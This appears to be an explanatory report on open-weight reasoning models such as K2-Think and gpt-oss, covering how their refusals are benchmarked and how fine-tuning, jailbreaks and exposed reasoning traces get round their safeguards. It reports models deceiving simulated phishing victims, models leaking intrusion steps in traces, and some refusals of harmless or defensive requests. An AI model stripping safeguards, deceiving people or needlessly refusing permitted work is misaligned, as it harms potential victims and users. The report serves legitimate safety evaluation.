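# Open-weight reasoning models: how they are released, how their safeguards hold up, and how their performance claims are checked

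## What an open-weight reasoning model is, and where its safeguards sit

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend mostly on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained weights, run the model on their own hardware, and alter it.

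### What a release contains

Developers release the weights as a set of large files, usually on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A licence sets the terms of use, and a model card or a longer technical report describes how the developer trained and tested the model. The developer often also hosts the model for people without suitable hardware, who can use it through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests).

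The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42 released the reasoning model K2-Think on 9 September 2025. They built it by further training Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The technical report, *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), lists the weights, the code for training and running the model, a public website and an API available on request.

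Open-weight models have licences that vary in what they permit. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence but limited commercial use of a 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese account of a study by the analyst firm RedMonk. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, so it is uncertain how far a conventional open-source licence binds anyone who downloads them.

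People often call these models "open source", but most are not. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. A fully open release includes both, so an outsider with enough computing power could repeat the training. The two best-known definitions, from the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation, treat openness as a spectrum. K2-Think is partway along it. Its makers published their code and trained on public datasets, but started from a base model that someone else had trained.

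### Reasoning traces, and how to read the scores

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called the reasoning trace, and they can be very long. K2-Think's responses to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) averaged about 20,000 tokens. To build K2-Think, Cheng and colleagues first trained a base model to imitate worked solutions with long traces. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program can check. A hosted service can hide the trace or show only a summary, but a user running a downloaded copy can read all of it, because the trace is the first part of the model's output.

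Models usually choose words with some randomness, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The standard score, pass@1, is the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and careful developers average it over repeated runs. Averaging matters on small tests such as the AIME, which has 30 questions a year, because one lucky answer raises a single run's score by more than three percentage points. Cheng and colleagues averaged 16 runs, or 480 attempts in total.

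Best-of-N means generating N answers and submitting the one that a selector prefers. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.6 on each independent try. The chance that at least one of three tries is right is $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$. A perfect selector would reach that figure, while a random one would score 0.6, so a best-of-N score depends on the selector as well as the model. K2-Think uses N = 3. One outside language model writes a plan before K2-Think starts, and another compares the finished answers in pairs. The complete system is therefore larger than the 32-billion-parameter model that users download, which is relevant to its makers' claim that it matches much bigger models.

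Comparing models by parameter count also takes care. In a dense model such as Qwen2.5-32B, every parameter is used to produce every token. Many larger models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router picks a few of the network's many sub-networks for each token. Total parameters are all those in the model's files, and active parameters are the ones used for a given token. The model table of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count roughly determines how much arithmetic each token requires. This Qwen3 has seven times as many total parameters as K2-Think but about two-thirds as many active ones.

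### One harmful request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone uses a developer's hosted service to ask a reasoning model for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. The person has an account, and the developer may have checked who holds it. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests, can block the message. If the message gets through, the model may refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the model complies, an output filter can stop the answer before it reaches the user. If the service displays the model's reasoning trace, a filter that covers only the final answer will miss harmful detail in the trace. If all of these safeguards fail, the developer still has a record of the exchange, and can monitor for accounts that keep sending such requests and close them.

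The refusal in this sequence is a weight-level safeguard, meaning it is trained into the model's parameters. The filters, the monitoring and the account check are system-level safeguards, which run outside the model.

When the same request goes to a downloaded copy, most of the sequence is missing. There is no account, and there are no filters, because those ran on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. The message goes straight to the model, and the only remaining obstacle is the model's own training. If the model complies, nothing intercepts the answer, and the developer never learns of it. Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider this very valuable, but they also call such tools trivial for the user to disable. The filter therefore helps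 a company that wants its product to behave well but does not stop a person who wants the harmful answer.

The remaining safeguard is also easier to attack. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, can work on both hosted and downloaded models. Someone who holds the weights can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal activity so that it behaves differently. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them laborious. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened a model's refusals, so a firm that adapts a copy to its own business may weaken the safeguard without noticing.

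The strongest open-weight models are too big for a home computer; @IT describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as impractical to run locally. Many people will use such a model through a hosting company, which can add its own filters. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, who can afford to serve and retrain them. That seems right, but the barrier is money and skill, and a user who dislikes one host's filters can move to another.

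### Why a later fix does not reach old copies

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of gpt-oss-120b, but that would not change the copies already on other people's machines. The update would help only where the people running the model chose to install it, and those who benefit from the flaw would have a reason not to.

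The K2-Think technical report describes weak results on requests involving cyberattacks and physical harm, and ongoing work to improve the system in its "public facing deployment". Changes to the hosted service protect people who use the website, but don't affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Any developer can release a closed model's weights later, but can't recall them after release.

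### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on what the downloadable models can do. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months.

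*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer but similar estimate using a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. It counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until the next open release, so measuring it on release day makes open models look closer to closed ones than Epoch's daily average does.

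Evaluators who look only at cyber capability find a somewhat longer lag. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, and placed it four to seven months behind the closed frontier. In earlier internal tests, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch's index.

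These numbers probably understate the gap. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But it cautions that private tests can make open models look weaker than they are, because testers often use third-party hosts, and some hosts serve the models badly. An index of public models also misses some of the best closed models, which their developers have not released. The gap may be widening too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models, because of tighter limits on chips and on learning from closed models' outputs.

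On public benchmarks, open-weight models appear to trail closed models by three to six months in general capability, though the true gap is plausibly longer. Either way, this leaves little time for safety planning. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill and its developer relies on filters and account checks to contain it, a downloadable model may have much the same skill within the year, without those safeguards.

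### What open weights make possible

Access to a model's weights lets people remove its safeguards, but it also lets outsiders check them. Researchers can audit a model for flaws and compare its behaviour with its developer's claims, using the same tools as an attacker. Some work is impossible without the weights, especially interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an open release that allowed independent safety research on a system near the frontier. However, the weights alone do not let anyone repeat the training, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, so it is easier for outsiders to examine how a model behaves than how it came to behave that way.

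A more everyday benefit is privacy, since a hospital or law firm can run a downloaded model on its own machines and send no records to an outside company. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI warns about misuse but counts private hosting among the advantages, along with lower cost, customisation and the inability of any provider to withdraw the model. The last of these follows from the irreversibility of release, which benefits users who depend on the model.

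The strongest recent case for defensive use comes from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, the company first asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. It then turned to GLM, which it could use without those restrictions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders: a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case shows that a refusal can block a defender when it most needs help, but not that defenders gain more than attackers from a model that refuses less. CAISI found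 that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow assistance with developing cyber exploits, whoever is asking.

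## The safety tests that developers publish

Developers usually measure how reliably a model refuses by testing it on a refusal benchmark, a fixed set of requests that a safe model should turn down. A judge labels each response safe or unsafe, and the score is the share labelled safe. Developers who run several benchmarks often average the scores. The attack success rate is the share of responses labelled unsafe under an attack, so a model that responds safely to 72% of requests under that attack has an attack success rate of 28%.

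### What the judge counts as safe

The judge is usually another language model, because people take too long to read thousands of responses. Its instructions can change the score a good deal, so two laboratories can run the same requests on the same model and publish different scores. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with four other models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. On three of their benchmarks, a response counted as safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the harmful request. A model that refuses in its first sentence and then offers a useful hint fails under this rule, but would pass if the judge only looked for a refusal. Their phishing test came without a definition of a safe response, so they wrote one that required the model never to try to deceive the simulated victim during the conversation.

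A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests, so careful testers also send harmless requests that look dangerous. Zhou and colleagues used 250 of these from a benchmark called XSTest. One was a request for Harry Potter's criminal history, and a 70-billion-parameter model in the R1 family replied that it had no access to internal company information. But all five models fully answered at least 92.8% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini, a hosted model, had the lowest rate, but it also responded safely to far more of the harmful requests than any of the open-weight models did.

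A share of safe responses also treats all unsafe responses as equally bad. In the phishing test, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, both scored zero, meaning that each tried to deceive the victim in all 200 conversations. But when Zhou and colleagues had a model grade the attempts, R1's persuasion scored 3.78 out of 5 and V3's scored 2.58. The refusal score alone would show no difference between them. (The grader was Llama 3.3, which was also one of the five models under test, so the exact grades deserve some caution.)

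### K2-Think's score, taken apart

Cheng and colleagues tested K2-Think on 23 public safety benchmarks. They sampled 100 cases from each benchmark and reported a "safe score" between 0 and 1 for each. They then grouped the benchmarks into four areas, averaged the scores within each area, and averaged the four results to get 0.75, which they describe as "a solid baseline of safety".

| Area | Benchmarks | Average | Lowest score | Highest score |
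|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content refusal | 7 | 0.83 | 0.49 (physical harm) | 0.99 (harmful questions) |
| Conversational robustness | 3 | 0.89 | 0.73 (DICES350) | 0.99 (DialogueSafety) |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 3 | 0.56 | 0.35 (prompt extraction) | 0.86 (personal information) |
| Jailbreak resistance | 10 | 0.72 | 0.37 (LatentJailbreak) | 0.96 (few-shot attack) |

K2-Think's averages cover a wide spread of scores. Its 0.83 for refusing harmful content is an average across seven benchmarks. The model scored 0.95 or more on four of them, but 0.56 on HarmBench, a general set of harmful instructions, and 0.49 on the physical-harm set.

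The lowest scores also matter to different people. K2-Think scored 0.35 on the prompt-extraction benchmark, which measures how well a model protects its system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's message. That is a problem for a company running the model as a public service, but not for someone running a downloaded copy, who writes the system prompt themselves. K2-Think scored 0.47 on cyberattack assistance, which suggests that it gave an unsafe response to about half of the requests for help with hacking. This matters most on a downloaded copy, where no filter backs up the model's refusals. The average gives these two scores equal weight.

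Each benchmark's weight in the overall score depends on how many benchmarks happened to fall into its area. Each cybersecurity benchmark makes up a twelfth of the score, and each jailbreak benchmark only a fortieth. If K2-Think had scored a perfect 1 on LatentJailbreak instead of 0.37, its overall score would have risen by less than 0.02. The weighting doesn't distort the total much, since a plain average of all 23 benchmarks also comes to 0.75.

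A bigger difficulty is that Cheng and colleagues give safety results only for K2-Think, although they compared it with 11 other models on mathematics, code and science. A reader therefore can't tell whether 0.75 is good for a model of this kind. The report also has no safety scores for Qwen2.5-32B, the model K2-Think started from, so a reader can't tell how the reasoning training affected the model's refusals.

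That comparison would have been useful. DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter R1 model by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 on reasoning output from R1. Zhou and colleagues found that it was less safe than the original Llama on all four of their main benchmarks. On tests of misuse involving a code interpreter, the share of safe responses fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. K2-Think's makers also trained their model to imitate another model's reasoning, and neither of the two training phases they describe was aimed at safety. K2-Think presumably learned to refuse from the examples it imitated, which included general chat.

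### The error in a score from 100 requests

Suppose the 100 requests are a random draw from a much larger pool, and the model responds safely to a share $p$ of that pool. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and $p$, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of requests. For the cyberattack score, $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.53 / 100} \approx 0.05$. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.37 to 0.57. So the test shows that K2-Think often gave unsafe responses, but can't show whether it did so more or less than half the time.

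Near the top of the scale this simple interval is too narrow, so statisticians use a corrected version, the Wilson interval. For a score of 0.99 it runs from about 0.95 to just under 1. K2-Think's 0.97 on toxic content and 0.99 on harmful questions are therefore statistically indistinguishable. Comparing two models is harder because both scores contain error. If two models score near 0.5 on separate samples of 100, their scores must differ by about 0.14 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same requests usually reduces the error. A larger sample also helps, but halving the error takes four times as many requests. AIR-Bench, the largest benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, has 5,694 prompts, which brings the margin of error for a single score down to about 1.3 percentage points.

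Averaging reduces the error as well. The standard error of an average of $k$ independent scores is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \dots + \text{SE}_k^2}$$

For K2-Think's results, this gives a 95% margin of about 0.05 for the cybersecurity area and about 0.02 for the overall score. The overall score is the most precise but the least useful, because it averages across requests as different as toxic jokes and network intrusion and doesn't show how the model handles either.

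These margins cover only chance variation. A biased judge adds an error that testing more requests won't remove. If the judge wrongly passes one in ten unsafe responses, a true score of 0.47 becomes 0.52. Cheng and colleagues don't name a judge in their safety section, so outsiders can't check for this bias.

Safety tests can also miss harmful answers because a model's responses to the same request vary. Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If a model complies with a request 20% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in five tries is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$. A benchmark that sends the request only once would have an 80% chance of counting the model as safe on it. Cheng and colleagues averaged repeated runs for their mathematics scores, but they don't mention repeated runs in their safety section.

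### Whether K2 Think V2 is safer

The university released a 70-billion-parameter successor on 27 January 2026, built on its own base model rather than Alibaba's. The announcement, MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), has a new table of results from the team's pre-release safety tests. V2 scored 98.20% on content and public safety, 97.98% on truthfulness and reliability, 97.25% on societal alignment (discrimination, bias and toxicity), and 83.00% on data and infrastructure, which covers privacy, personal information and physical safety. The developers rated the risk as low in the first three areas and "Critical" in the last, but still released the weights. Neither the announcement nor the model card gives the thresholds for these ratings or explains how a Critical rating should affect a release.

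The overall safety scores for the two versions are not comparable, because they cover different areas. *K2 Think V2*, the model card from the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), reports four scores that average 94.1%, against 75% for the first version. It uses the same label as the 2025 report, "Safety-4", but the four areas have changed. Jailbreak resistance, which made up a quarter of the first version's score, is no longer one of them. Truthfulness is new, and physical safety has moved from harmful-content refusal to data and infrastructure. Some of V2's best results are also in categories where the first version was already strong, such as toxic content, where it scored 0.97. An unknown part of the rise therefore comes from the change of categories.

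Scores on individual benchmarks might be comparable between the two versions. The announcement links to a fuller safety report, and any benchmark run on both versions with the same judge would allow a fair comparison. The weights of both versions are also public, and MBZUAI names the framework it used for V2, libra-eval, so anyone with suitable hardware could run the same tests on both models. With a hosted model, the developer may have withdrawn the older version by the time someone wants to check.

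The size of V2's improvement on cyberattacks is also unclear. MBZUAI reports that V2 refused 89.5% of requests to generate exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), an improvement of "over 66%" from previous releases, but it doesn't state the baseline. Compared with the first version's cyberattack score of 47%, the gain would be 90% in relative terms or 42.5 percentage points, so the 66% presumably refers to some other test. V2 probably is better at refusing these requests, given how low the first version scored.

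MBZUAI also says that the earlier model refused harmless requests and that V2 no longer does. The 2025 report included no test of over-refusal, and the V2 announcement and model card give no score for it. According to the card, IFM tested only the highest of V2's three levels of reasoning effort. Anyone who downloads the model can switch to the other two, where the published scores, including the safety scores, may not hold.

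### What other developers disclose

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of a widely downloaded 2025 model family from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face, and recorded how much each developer had written about safeguards that matter especially for open weights. Six of the ten mentioned removing harmful material from the training data or something similar, with coverage ranging from a sentence (Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3) to a dedicated section (IBM's Granite 3.3). None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing copies after release. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards.

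This survey measures how much developers wrote about their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. The survey also leaves out ordinary refusal tests and the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published. Still, when a developer reports nothing, people choosing a model can't tell whether it did the safety work.

OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only one of the ten models whose developer had published tests of malicious fine-tuning before release, in a separate paper. The main weakness of a refusal score for an open-weight model is that it describes the model only as downloaded, and tests of malicious fine-tuning address this. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests of tampering, developers will have a reason to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

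Among the 2026 models, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 shows some progress in safety testing and disclosure. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. Testing before release matters because a developer can still act on a bad result while it holds the only copy. CAISI noted that Z.AI had published no cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2, but the model card for *GLM-5.3* includes CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce real software vulnerabilities. The card gives the agent software version, sampling settings and time limit, and notes that the model had no web tools.

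CyberGym measures skill, however, and a high score doesn't show whether a model would refuse to use that skill for an attacker. A developer can document its capability tests thoroughly and its safety tests barely at all. K2-Think's report has the same imbalance. Cheng and colleagues give the temperature, length limit and number of runs for their capability tests, but only the benchmarks and sample size for their safety tests.

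In its model card for V4, DeepSeek says that it excludes credit card numbers and unique identification information from its training sources. This protects people whose details are online, but it has little bearing on how the model responds to requests for help with a crime.

### The bare model or the hosted service

A safety score also depends on whether the tester used the bare weights or a service with filters around them. Cheng and colleagues don't specify which they tested. They call K2-Think a "system" throughout, so their version may have included the outside planner and selector, which a downloaded copy lacks.

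The same question affects comparisons between open and closed models. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, o3-mini responded safely to 80.9% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4%. A gap that large almost certainly reflects a difference in training. But the researchers acknowledge that outsiders can't see all of o3-mini's safety mechanisms, so they can't tell how much of its score comes from the weights and how much from any safeguards OpenAI runs around them.

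Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights along with a technical report and some of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), so in principle anyone can test the bare model. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At two bytes each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for K2-Think. Most people who want to check Kimi's refusals will therefore use a hosted copy, and may end up measuring the host's filters.

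Anzen Research (2026), a small self-published project, audited Kimi K3 both through a filtered service and using the bare weights. It treats its results from the filtered service, with reasoning switched on, as a lower bound on the model's bad behaviour. The bare weights gave different results, but they were tested with a different reasoning setting, so the audit can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the reasoning. Its author published the complete logs, so others can check the scoring without running the model. CAISI, a government tester, found that Kimi K3's safeguards allow assistance with developing cyber exploits.

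To repeat a refusal test exactly, an outsider needs the weights, the particular requests, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and the judge with its instructions. K2-Think's benchmarks are public, but its developers did not identify the judge or list the sampled cases. An outsider who got 0.60 on the cyberattack set instead of the published 0.47 would not know whether the developers had made a mistake.

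### Why reasoning traces need a separate score

A reasoning model's trace can contain much of what the user wanted even when its final answer is a refusal. A judge that reads only the answer will mark the response as safe. To find out how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues split the output of two R1 models into the trace and the final answer and gave both to the same judge with the same instructions. The table shows the percentage that the judge labelled safe.

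| Benchmark | R1, answer | R1, trace | R1-70b, answer | R1-70b, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (general safety policies) | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| MITRE (cyberattack requests) | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Code interpreter misuse | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| WildGuard (jailbreaks) | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

The trace was less safe than the answer in all eight comparisons, but the size of the gap varied a lot. On the cyberattack requests, R1's gap was about 10 prompts out of 377, partly because so few of its answers were safe that the traces could not be much worse. On the jailbreak set, its gap was about 116 prompts out of 810. Over two-fifths of its safe answers in that set no longer count as safe if the trace must be safe too.

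The jailbreak figures are not fully consistent. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues report a 73.9% attack success rate against R1 on this benchmark, which would mean 26.1% of answers were safe, not 33.2%. The main text doesn't explain the difference. The gap between trace and answer is about twice as large as this difference, so the direction of the result looks sound even if its exact size is doubtful.

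When the researchers read the outputs, they found two main patterns. In the more serious one, the model produces harmful content that an attacker could use, identifies the request as illegal or unethical only near the end, and then refuses. In one example, R1 listed ways of getting into an organisation's network before refusing. In the other pattern, the model identifies the risk early and turns to a safer version of the task, but includes some relevant general information along the way. The judge marks both kinds of trace as unsafe, although the second gives an attacker much less. A single score covering both therefore probably overstates the amount of seriously harmful material.

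Reasoning also seems to help with refusals in some cases. Whether an R1 model refuses usually depends on whether it considers safety in its trace, and on the jailbreak set it sometimes recognized disguised harmful requests. Attacks in that set succeeded 73.9% of the time against R1 and 84.6% against the non-reasoning V3. R1 did worse on the code-interpreter tests, giving safe answers only 49.6% of the time, compared with 82.2% for V3. The trace can help the model catch a harmful request, but it can also expose harmful content.

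The answer score is the right one for a hosted service that hides the trace. A service that displays the trace must also filter it, which is expensive because traces are long. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a classifier that reasons about content is hard to run on everything because it is slow and costly, so the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what the slower one examines.

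The trace score is the relevant one for a downloaded copy, but Cheng and colleagues do not mention traces in their safety section. Researchers also used the model's visible reasoning to jailbreak it, according to SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*.

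## Testing what a model can do once its safeguards are removed

When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that the model responded safely to between 97.9% and 99.3% of harmful requests on a standard jailbreak test, depending on the category. On the same day, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study in which its own researchers trained the model to stop refusing. Their training brought the refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero and kept the model's performance on general science questions.

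A refusal score describes only the model as downloaded, and it can hide how capable that model is. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed its refusals, it drew on knowledge already in its weights and scored about 62%, against a rough expert baseline of 20%.

In a worst-case test, the developer looks for that hidden capability before release by acting as an attacker. It removes the refusals, tries to make the model better at dangerous tasks, and measures the result. Tse and colleagues consider this necessary before any open-weight release. They argue that a developer is in effect releasing every variant that other people will make from the model, and that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on what the worst variant could do.

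### How OpenAI played the attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. (Someone who could would have little use for the download.)

OpenAI's researchers studied two domains, biology and cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers judged gpt-oss too far from the danger level there for extra training to matter. For biology, they trained the model in an environment with a web browser and specialist material. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable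 system to find a hidden string. They blocked websites that contained the solutions. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

The framework's "High" threshold was the main yardstick. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI asked two questions before releasing the weights:

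1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology or cybersecurity?
2. Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

To answer these questions, the researchers compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology only, they also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either domain.

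### What the altered models scored

Wallace and colleagues present their biology scores in charts. The percentages below come from Papernotes' unofficial summary, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, except for the expert baselines, which come from OpenAI.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
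| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Experts | 63 (80th percentile) | about 20 | 42 (median) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

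These numbers are approximate. The altered gpt-oss beats o3 by one point on tacit knowledge (the unwritten know-how of laboratory work) in the paper's text, but trails it by about one point in the summary. The other columns match the paper's account, with o3 ahead on the remaining three tests and the open models within noise of gpt-oss on the long-form questions.

The last two columns show results from tests of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, and TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that scientists wrote up from their own work and that are not available online. Every model did worse than the experts on both, even though the researchers had trained gpt-oss specifically to debug protocols.

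Further training made little difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where they had to carry out an attack from start to finish, and no model completed any of the five unaided.

That last result is reassuring, but it can't show how close any model is to succeeding, because every model scored zero. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If all 30 attempts at a task fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 12 times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Failure on all five networks makes it unlikely that the rate is that high on all of them, but it could still be that high on any one.

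### Below a closed model that was below the threshold

OpenAI's first argument for release is that o3 is below the High threshold and the altered gpt-oss is below o3, so the altered gpt-oss is also below High. This works if o3 was well below the threshold and the altered gpt-oss was clearly below o3. In biology, both conditions are less certain than they seem.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and reviewed the study's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI was using. On the fourth, ProtocolQA, it scored 39%, only three points below the median of the 19 scientists who took the test. The test has 108 questions, so the margin of error on o3's score is about nine points. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product from the month before, as High in biology.

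The gap between the altered gpt-oss and o3 depends on the test. Wallace and colleagues report that their altered models performed about as well as o3 on average in four further evaluations run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. On the long-form questions in the table, the altered gpt-oss and o3 are half a point apart. Most of the evidence for a real gap comes from protocol debugging, where the altered gpt-oss scores 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA and about 14 below the median scientist.

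Basing the biology conclusion on troubleshooting is sensible, because a novice's experiments will go wrong, and a model that can recite the theory but can't explain what went wrong is much less useful. But the conclusion then depends heavily on one skill, measured with two small tests. One outside reviewer urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

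The argument is stronger for cybersecurity, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below the High level in that area, and the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3 on any of the tests.

### What METR saw, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, all outside the company, to review its method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says that this process did not change its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

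The review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could implement within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an altered version of o4-mini, a hosted model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR did not run its own tests or assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

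METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several of the resulting changes made the simulated attack stronger or the measurements more trustworthy:

- OpenAI added training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely.
- It fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and retested all the models.
- It spelled out what resources it assumed an attacker would have.
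- It published results for a version of gpt-oss with only the refusals removed, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability.
- It showed how scores changed with more computation at the time of answering, though METR found this for only one evaluation.
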